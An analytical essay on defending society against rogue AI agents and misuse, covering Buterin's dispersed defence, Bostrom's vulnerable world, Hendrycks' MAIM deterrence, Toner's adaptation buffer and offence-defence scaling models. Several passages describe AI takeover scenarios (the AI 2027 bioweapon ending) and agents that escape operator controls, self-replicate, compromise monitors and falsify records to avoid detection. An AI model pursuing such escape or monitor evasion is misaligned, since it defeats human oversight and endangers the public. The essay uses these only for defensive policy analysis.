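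Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give everyone with a server or a laboratory a reason to secure it. Liability would probably work best on cloud companies and power utilities, which can afford good security. A small business such as a dentist's office could do little to stop a superhuman hacker and couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

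The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give similar advice but start from very different assumptions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they don't think superintelligence is a useful guide to policy. They argue that resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, works better than restricting who may have powerful models. Restriction is hard to enforce because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. It also creates single points of failure, because a few companies hold the technology and everyone else has no practice coping with it.

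Those who doubt that restricting AI models will work would rather place defences where attacks arrive. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, but a mail provider can scan for suspicious links and a browser can block them. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a short time, which supports these doubts, though a few months of restriction may still give people useful time to fix vulnerabilities. However, resilience only helps if there are survivors to recover, and a sufficiently bad pandemic may leave none.

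Buterin admits that time is the weak point of his programme. The criticism he found most compelling was that the programme would be fine if strong AI were half a century away, but it may be only a few years away. If he became convinced that liability rules were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Coming from an opponent of central control, this concession suggests that dispersed defence and some ability to slow AI development are more compatible than their supporters often imply.

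### Replacing insecure foundations

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann treat secure computing as a prerequisite for every other defence. An air filter, for example, won't help if an agent can hack the factory that makes it. They expect knowledge of how to build artificial general intelligence to spread quickly, even if its inventors lock up the first system. Once such systems are loose, only the rules that other systems enforce can limit them, and those rules are only as secure as the software they run on.

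They claim that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. Their main example is capability-based security. On an ordinary computer, a program usually inherits most of its user's permissions, so a game can read the user's tax returns. In a capability-based system, the game receives permission to use only the screen and its own saved files. It can't even request access to the tax returns, so an agent that took over the game would gain very little.

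Secure systems are hard to adopt because the world has already built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations, and nobody will throw it away. Peterson and colleagues propose a "genetic takeover", a term from biology, in which a secure system grows up inside the old one, works alongside it, and gradually replaces it. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way. Earthquake codes similarly let owners reinforce old buildings during other renovations rather than demolish them all at once. Peterson and colleagues most urgently recommend upgrading the software of the American power grid, where Lloyd's estimated that a cyberattack could cause up to $1 trillion in damage.

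They acknowledge that, as of 2017, industry had not widely adopted any of the secure systems they list. Nor did they expect a disaster to change this. After a major breach, they thought, frightened organisations would put even more effort into standard methods that don't work, because an emergency is a bad time to try something unfamiliar. This prediction is discouraging for a programme that depends on voluntary adoption. AI that writes and checks code could make rebuilding much cheaper, which would weaken the economic excuse for delay, but organisations would still be reluctant to try unfamiliar methods.

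For physical threats, Peterson and colleagues propose a network of automatic watchers that also watch one another. The watchers would reveal nothing to humans unless someone crossed a tripwire that everybody had agreed on in advance. The network would maintain "an effective monopoly of force" by acting against any watcher that malfunctioned. Such a monopoly is in tension with the paper's focus on decentralised approaches. Spreading the watchers across many countries would make abuse harder, but whoever writes the network's rules would still hold a great deal of power.

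### The argument over *AI 2027*

Optimists and pessimists have rarely answered each other in detail. One exception is the debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a misaligned system called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

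In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it also has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He doesn't dispute the scenario's dates, although his own are later.

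He gives rough estimates of this for disease. Better air might cut transmission to a quarter, prompt warnings to infected people might cut it to a third of that, and a modest boost to the immune system might divide it by another 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so the outbreak would die out, though barely at the top of the range. A 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. His claim therefore depends on getting nearly all of the reduction, almost everywhere, against a pathogen no worse than measles.

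Buterin says that a biological war with AI would remain extremely dangerous. He aims only to deter an attack. An AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk one that would probably fail, at least in part.

He thinks the defences can survive long enough to work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control all the local forces that provide physical security, can't hack them all at once, and doesn't persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. He expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers with the best bug-finding AI could remove the flaws before releasing a program. He knows that most security experts disagree, and his trend line for falling bug rates is weak evidence because it comes from a chatbot's survey. To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Politicians,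 officials and programmers would need these first.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that nobody in the scenario learns how to make a loyal AI. In it, the world's best systems are all misaligned and have already used their lead to absorb or bankrupt their rivals. Abram Demski adds in the same discussion that all the defensive technology would come from those systems, which could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or invent a poor version. Lukas Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

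These replies succeed against Buterin's use of the scenario, because he accepted its premises, which exclude a good second-best AI. They don't show that those premises will hold in the real world. The disagreement is largely about how far behind the best well-behaved system would be. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month gap would be fatal, and he would feel better with several companies within three months of the leader. Even then, he doubts that any of them would have an aligned system, because alignment work would probably delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson thinks six months would be fine, because installing physical equipment across the world, and taking over the world, would take years anyway.

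Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about tactics. Buterin wants defence to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", because hunting requires universal surveillance and a powerful AI could seize the surveillance system. Kokotajlo would prefer armour too, but he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since body armour for everyone isn't practical. He suggests deciding case by case. That seems right, because armour works better against some threats than others. For example, filtering a city's air can protect it against any pathogen, known or unknown, but not against a stolen missile.

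Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defences in time. If defensive AI always stays ahead, he asks, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why did nobody build it beforehand? One missing product is weak evidence, but his question is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that a defence will exist because it is possible.

### The attacker's dilemma

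In 2009 Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intruders on computer networks, reversed the idea that attackers need to succeed only once. An intruder who wants to stay hidden has to avoid every alarm, because the defender needs only one to go off. Security specialists call this the attacker's dilemma.

Take an agent that wants to cause a disaster. It might have to escape its operator's controls, copy itself to another machine, earn or steal money, rent more computers, recruit a helper, obtain materials and so on, and each step may give it away. If the chance of detection at each step is d, and the steps are independent, the chance of being caught somewhere in n steps is

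c = 1 − (1 − d)^n.

If defenders have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the agent at each of 20 steps, it gets through all 20 undetected about 12 per cent of the time, so they still catch it about 88 per cent of the time.

| Chance of detection at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Being caught matters to a calculating attacker because of what follows. Let G be what it gains from success and L what it loses if someone catches it. The attack pays only if the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment:

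(1 − c) × G > c × L.

At an 88 per cent chance of capture, an attack is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than seven times the loss from capture. At 18 per cent, the gain need only be a little over a fifth of the loss. Defenders can therefore discourage an attack by adding steps to it, watching each step more closely, raising the penalty or making success less valuable, as good backups do.

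All of this assumes that the steps are independent, and a clever agent would try to make them dependent. If it takes over the monitoring system at the third step and falsifies the records from then on, it runs a real risk of detection only in the first three steps, and the chance of catching it drops from 88 to 27 per cent. This makes defence by several organisations that don't share software valuable, because an agent that compromises one monitor still has to get past the others. The 10 per cent figure is also invented, and only real incidents can show the true one.

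An alarm also has to come early enough. If the agent can complete 15 of its 20 steps in the time responders need to act, only an alarm in the first five steps helps, and the chance of one is 41 per cent. If the agent finishes all 20 before anyone reacts, the alarm only helps investigators afterwards. A purely digital attack might finish that quickly, but one that requires a laboratory, a shipment or a building site could not. Defenders can also slow some digital steps, for example by holding large payments for a day.

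Backups weaken both parts of the argument. An agent with a spare copy elsewhere loses little when defenders delete one, so L is close to zero, and it can try again. If each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 73 per cent. But the defenders will have seen the failures. Suppose they learn enough from the first to raise detection from 10 to 20 per cent a step. The chance that any of the ten attempts succeeds then falls to about 21 per cent. An agent could launch all ten at once so that defenders have no time to learn, but at least one would almost certainly set off an alarm, and catching one copy may help defenders find others that use the same method.

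Deterrence is useless against an agent that doesn't fear punishment, but the 88 per cent still applies, because defenders stop any agent they catch in time. Its human helpers, and anyone who released it deliberately, may fear prison.

Developers also have some control over fear, since L depends on how people treat systems that behave well. If a developer promised to store retired models rather than delete them, and its models believed the promise, a self-preserving system would have something to lose by misbehaving. The promise would not deter an agent that cared only about causing harm, so defenders would have to catch that agent in time or survive what it did.

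## The case for keeping the strongest systems in few hands

Punishment cannot deter every attacker, and people may not survive every attack that gets through. Those who doubt that air filters, secure software and AI monitoring will be ready in time conclude that few people should be able to launch such attacks. Some would leave the strongest systems with a handful of governments and companies, some would trust a single guardian with them, and others want nobody to build them.

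### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it luck that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

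Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary so widely that some people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

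Reducing the number of people who want to cause such destruction would achieve little, because nobody knows how many of them it would take. Depending on the technology, it might take a single person or someone in each of several hundred cities. Halving their number helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude across a range of three to six, halving covers only 0.3 of one order, so the risk falls by roughly 5 to 10 per cent, which matches Bostrom's figures. By the same reasoning, removing half the world's dangerous AI agents might not help much if the other half could still do the damage.

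He therefore looks to policing that stops almost every attempt. His most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A country that refused to take part, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, would become a haven for attackers, so the world would also need an authority able to compel it, such as a global institution or one dominant superpower. Both the surveillance and the authority might have to exist in advance, because a dangerous discovery could leave only hours or days to respond.

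AI agents need chips to run on, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so watching those companies would be a more sensible way to stop rogue agents than watching everybody.

### Keeping chips and models from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose controls on AI modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They would let technologies that favour defence spread freely but restrict those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe, including AI that can design pathogens or hack critical infrastructure. They argue that developing a cure takes longer than releasing a disease, and that infrastructure operators may leave software unpatched for years or decades because the machines can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome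 browser, are easier to defend.

The first control is on chips. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip could also estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it from known landmarks, and disable itself in the wrong country. Or it could require regular cryptographic permission to keep working, so that a stolen chip would eventually stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect such features to reduce smuggling rather than end it.

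Developers would also guard their models' trained parameters, or weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to defeat well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees. They don't ask for protection against the most capable states, because that could take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as good at virology as an expert. Companies that keep their weights private would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities. The identity checks could let a virologist with a legitimate need get help that anonymous users are denied.

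These controls depend on one another. Publishing the weights removes the safeguards at the developer's end, a weakness that the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* also finds in models that run on local hardware. That leaves only chip controls, which are much better at preventing someone from training a huge new model than from running a small existing one. Nuclear weapons were easier to control. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* observes, nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, but they still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

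### Deterring rival projects with sabotage

States can make their own chips or buy them in bulk, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain governments. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose one country is about to let AI systems do all its AI research without human help. Even if thousands of artificial researchers sped up the work only tenfold, they would make a decade's progress in a year. Rivals would fear that the country would either dominate them or lose control of the AI. They would sabotage the project before it finished, and the country would not start it because it would know this.

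Rivals would escalate in steps, first spying, then secretly tampering with training, then openly attacking data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, and as a last resort using missiles or threatening targets unrelated to AI. Data centres are hard to protect. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and an insider could still sabotage it. Countries could make the standoff safer by explaining in advance what would provoke each step, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities.

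MAIM would protect against rogue agents only indirectly, by discouraging the reckless projects most likely to produce very powerful ones. It would not help against an agent that had already escaped, because that agent would have no national project to threaten.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even on states. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, finds no red line that rivals could reliably monitor. AI takes over research gradually, so a country can keep advancing without ever taking a step that clearly justifies an attack. Inspections would help, but rivals are supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, and they can't make that threat precise until they know what is happening inside the other country's AI projects.

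MIRI also thinks sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers whose training run is spoiled can restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A government that expected to win permanent dominance would hardly give up because of a delay, so its rivals would have to threaten something much worse, and the danger of war would grow. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also lists the ability to identify an attacker and retaliate among the missing conditions.

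Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither of these, because rivals act before the project succeeds and the risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it. That seems right. They also argue that vague red lines can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a training run inside a rival's data centre is easier to miss than a power grid failure, so the comparison doesn't solve the monitoring problem. Their best reply is that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until countries can verify one another's promises. Delaying a rival's project could be enough for that.

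Analysts disagree about how much a country has to fear from a rival's lead in AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, countries have less reason to bomb each other's data centres, though Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders will act on what they believe. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction, so his analysis supports the controls on chips and weights more than the threats between states.

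### One guardian, or no such systems at all

An older idea is to let one well-aligned system prevent anyone from building a rival. It would first carry out the pivotal act that Seth Herd fears responsible owners would put off, and then watch for new projects. Defenders would no longer face a stream of comparable attackers.

A guardian's appeal is that it replaces a yearly risk with a one-time risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a guardian has a 10 per cent chance of turning out disastrously, while a world of many developers has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The cumulative risk with many developers passes 10 per cent in the eleventh year and reaches 63 per cent within a century. But the guardian's risk is one-time only if nothing can go wrong later, and its controllers would eventually hand over to successors who might want something else from it.

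The race to create a guardian may be the most dangerous part of relying on one. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument in his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes four ways the race could end. The racers could stop, by agreement or under outside force; one could win and stop the rest; the racers could destroy one another's ability to continue; or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time, in which case he expects them either to lose control of it or to go to war.

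The winner of a race to build the strongest system would have to stop its rivals as well as beat them, and the rivals would know this. The system would threaten every adversary even if the leader could control it, and everybody if the leader could not. Nuclear-armed governments would therefore have a strong reason to seize or destroy the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on similar grounds, and add that satellites could easily spot the site.

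Aguirre concludes that nobody should build such systems. This avoids having to choose who should be trusted with them, but everyone competing to build them would have to stop, which he admits would take unprecedented coordination between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt unrealistic because armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MIRI suggests that countries could make a halt enforceable by setting limits much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, where violations are easier to see. They would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, at least for a while.

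Verification could still be a serious obstacle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts. This goal is more modest than a halt, and a recognisably military system could still go rogue.

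A halt would also do nothing about models that people have already downloaded, but it would stop attackers from getting much stronger. The dispersed defences that Buterin and others propose could then be adequate when they otherwise would not be.

### Trusting the few

Restriction gives a great deal of power to whoever is exempt. Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to show that another system works better. Even unused surveillance equipment would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for someone to switch on.

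He suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it and each official sees only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more oppressive one begun in panic. These replies are somewhat persuasive, but the safeguards would have to survive emergencies that make governments want to remove them. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer several responsible states to one, partly because a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could build an unshakable dictatorship. If several states hold such systems, each can resist the others, but there are also more places where something can go wrong.

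Developers trusted with the strongest systems may produce rogue agents too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's, and any plausible list of trusted developers would include OpenAI. Restriction reduces the number of developers a rogue agent might come from, but those that remain have the most capable systems.

Restricting the strongest systems could make a leak worse. If the best restricted model is two years ahead of everything else, a thief who copies it, or an agent that escapes with its own weights, faces a public whose defences are two years behind. The danger is smaller when the gap is only a few months, or when the developer gives defenders early access to the model. Restriction therefore has to include a way to get the benefits to defenders. Otherwise, a longer delay may leave them more exposed to mistakes by the few who hold the strongest models.

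### What a few months are worth

The falling costs that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise also make restriction harder. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced systems of the day, which require vast data centres that governments can find, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid. The second kind becomes harder every year because the same capability gets cheaper. She says that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Epoch AI's comparison with consumer graphics cards suggests a year or less.

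If bombs needed less and less uranium, she writes, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restriction becomes less feasible as developers multiply and blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

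Toner would use restriction to lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare for a capability it knows is coming. Governments could use that time to help infrastructure companies rework their security, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and plan how to recover from attacks. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. If tests give six months' warning before a restricted model acquires a capability, and open models follow four months after it does, defenders have ten months to prepare rather than the four they would have without the warning.

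Her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests. She presents this as an alternative to nonproliferation, but they themselves call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and want to use the time it provides to make society more resilient.

How much a buffer of a few months helps depends on how fast defenders can use it. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every h months. After a buffer of t months, the share still vulnerable is 2^(−t/h). The repair speeds below are invented.

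| Time to fix half the remaining machines | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 years | 89% | 79% | 71% |

Going from four months to eight protects another 23 per cent of machines at the middle speed, against about 6 per cent at the fast speed and 10 per cent at the slow one. Fast defenders have already repaired most machines by the fourth month, while slow ones repair few more in the extra time. Defenders can do better than the table suggests if they start with hospitals and power stations. But if a single unrepaired machine is all an attacker needs, even the best figure in the table may not be good enough.

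New capabilities also keep arriving. If a dangerous one appeared every four months and the same engineers needed six months to prepare for each, they would fall two months further behind each time. A short buffer is therefore much more useful when one repair protects against many threats.

Toner accepts that the buffer may prove too short. A new technique could make models already in circulation much better at hacking without any warning. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines.

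## Whether growth in numbers and resources favours attacker or defender

Suppose AI made attackers and defenders each ten times as productive. People who expect defence to fail tend to assume that this would favour attackers, and people who expect defence to hold tend to assume that it would favour defenders. Both may be right, since the growth could favour attackers at one stage and defenders at another.

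Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides' investments grow together. Political scientists often assume that if $3 million of attacking forces can beat $1 million of defences, $6 million can beat $2 million, but the ratio an attacker needs can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders go round it, so a country gains far more from building the second half than from the first. Partly because of the cost, France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along its border with Belgium, and Germany's invasion plan in 1940 exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

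### Gaps first, then saturation

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at a limited number of points along a front. The defenders don't know which points it will choose, so they spread their troops evenly, while the attacker sends as many troops as will fit to a few points. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker loses more soldiers than it kills.

Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for 1,000 troops from each side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets.

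| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can break through in more places while the defenders are still spread thin. Later the defenders have enough troops to hold every point, and the attacker can't make up for this by crowding in more troops.

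The search for software flaws follows the same pattern. The attacker wants zero-days, which in this model are flaws that it has found and the defender has not. When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. When both search a lot, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. If a program has N flaws and each side finds a share f of them at random, the attacker has on average N × f × (1 − f) zero-days. With 100 flaws, this average rises to 25 when each side finds half of them, then falls towards zero as both find more.

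But even one zero-day may be enough, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes, so it also matters how likely the attacker is to have at least one. The chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is f(1 − f). If all the searches are independent, the chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 flaws is

1 − (1 − f(1 − f))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of zero-days | Chance of at least one |
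|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Defenders do eventually win, but only once both sides can find nearly every flaw. When each side finds the same share of flaws, anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent, the attacker is more than 99 per cent likely to have a way in. Even when both find 99 per cent, the defender is no safer than when both found 1 per cent. Large programs are harder still to defend. With 10,000 flaws, each side would have to find 99.999 per cent of them before the attacker's chance fell to 9.5 per cent.

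Assuming that attackers and defenders find flaws independently probably understates the defender's chances. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap favours the defender. If the attacker finds half the flaws and the defender has already found 99.9 per cent of those, the attacker's chance of having at least one zero-day is about 5 per cent, rather than almost 100. This is a good reason to give defenders the same models that attackers are likely to use.

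### New code, missing patches and idle defenders

The calculation assumes the program is finished, but developers keep adding code. Suppose defenders have removed every old flaw and an update introduces five new ones. If each side independently finds half of them, the attacker has a 76 per cent chance of at least one zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated searching to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find the large majority of flaws faster than developers create new ones.

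With a steady supply of new flaws, equal progress by attackers and defenders may not help either side. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws like customers in a queue, who arrive at one rate and leave at another. Quadrupling the speed of both sides left the typical length of the queue unchanged, while speeding up only the attackers made it much longer. For example, if five flaws appear each week and each stays open for two weeks, about ten are open at any time. If both sides become four times faster, 20 flaws appear each week and each stays open for half a week, so the number is still ten. If only the attackers speed up, it rises to 40.

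An unpatched flaw can also attract more attackers over time as word of it spreads. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that the expected number of break-ins stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and the work of patching them. For example, the number of attackers using a flaw might double every week. Expected attacks would then grow by a third a week if two-thirds of such flaws survived each week unpatched, but shrink by a third a week if only one-third did.

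Patches also protect only the machines that have them installed. If defenders find each of the 100 flaws with 99.9 per cent probability, an equally thorough attacker has a 9.5 per cent chance of getting into a machine with every available patch. That chance rises to over 99 per cent if the machine is missing a random 5 per cent of the patches, and better searching can't make up for patches that haven't been installed. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that AI will move the bottleneck from finding flaws to reviewing reports and releasing fixes.

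Many organisations may not search for their own flaws at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful long-run result assumes companies will invest in defence. If a company has 100 flaws and finds none of them, an attacker able to find just 5 per cent of them is almost certain to get in. If the company finds 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker able to find 10 per cent has only about a 1 per cent chance.

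In some conflicts defenders can't reach saturation however much they spend. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 2.5 out of 10 and 25 out of 100. Doubling the number of missiles and interceptors therefore always doubles the damage. To stop every missile, the ship would need a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might be able to form such a wall, since drones can hover and coordinate, but the two researchers are far from certain. They leave pathogens and phishing (tricking people into giving access) to future work.

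The earlier calculation about rogue agents, like the missile case, gave defenders a fixed chance of stopping each one. But catching one agent may teach defenders how to catch the next, whereas a ship's crew can hardly learn this way during a missile attack. So growth could favour defence if defenders share what they learn, and attack if they don't.

### Organisations and the cost of an attack

Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance between attack and defence shouldn't be judged by technology alone. She compares each side's gains minus its spending, and argues that both gains and spending depend heavily on how well organisations manage complicated systems. She accepts that the vast number of flaws gives attackers an advantage in principle. But defenders have full access to their own systems, and a competent organisation can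 check software before release and keep scanning and updating it afterwards. She attributes most failures of cyber defence up to 2017 to poor management.

Attackers have a harder time when they want to damage machinery. Besides hacking a control computer, they need to know how the plant behaves, and engineers often pass on that knowledge without writing it down. Slayton's main example is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, which probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. But both sides valued the programme far above what they spent, so a favourable cost ratio won't protect a target that an attacker wants badly enough.

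Skilled labour made up most of the costs of Stuxnet for both attacker and defender, and AI agents could make much of that labour cheaper. Attacks on machinery may stay expensive for longer than data theft because they rely more on unwritten knowledge, which is harder for agents to get. Cheaper labour would also help organisations that leave software unpatched because their staff lack time, but it would do little for those whose managers don't care about patching.

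### Whether history is reassuring

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thinks AI is unlikely to upset the balance, because earlier inventions rarely did. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have neither taken over the internet nor been eliminated. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of population, show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013. He tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because attackers must also defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes and a hacker has to secure their own computers, so a tool that makes attack easier also makes its users easier to attack.

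But war deaths are a poor measure of the balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that strong defences can make wars longer and so deadlier, as in the First World War. James Fearon's 1997 draft, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argues that changes in military technology and organisation have had the opposite effect on war to the one most theorists expect. The flat trend also hides large swings. A commenter on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* notes that the graph covers several orders of magnitude, and would be unhappy if pandemic deaths rose ten-thousandfold before returning to normal.

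Even a brief advantage can do permanent harm. A conquered people gains nothing if its conqueror later becomes vulnerable. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of America's National Defense University, describes the balance between attack and defence as constantly shifting through history. That is compatible with Tabarrok's flat average, but anyone facing an opponent who needs to win only once should worry about the shifts.

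Tabarrok argues that the balance between attack and defence stays stable because attackers must also defend themselves. The most serious objection is that past attackers needed somewhere to live afterwards, and an AI might not. A commenter on *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes this point, and the essay itself imagines an AI that poisons the atmosphere and needs no protection from the poison. Tabarrok's explanation fails for such an attacker, but it still applies to AI systems as long as they need people to keep them running.

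Higher spending on defence might also restore the balance. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that if $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay almost anything up to $10 billion for a countermeasure. The more damage an attacker threatens, the more it is worth spending to prevent it. This is persuasive where a countermeasure exists, there is time to build it, and the people who would suffer are the ones who pay for it. Often, however, the people who would pay bear only part of the damage. A water company that would lose $1 million from a hack has no commercial reason to buy a $2 million defence, even if the hack would cost its town $50 million.

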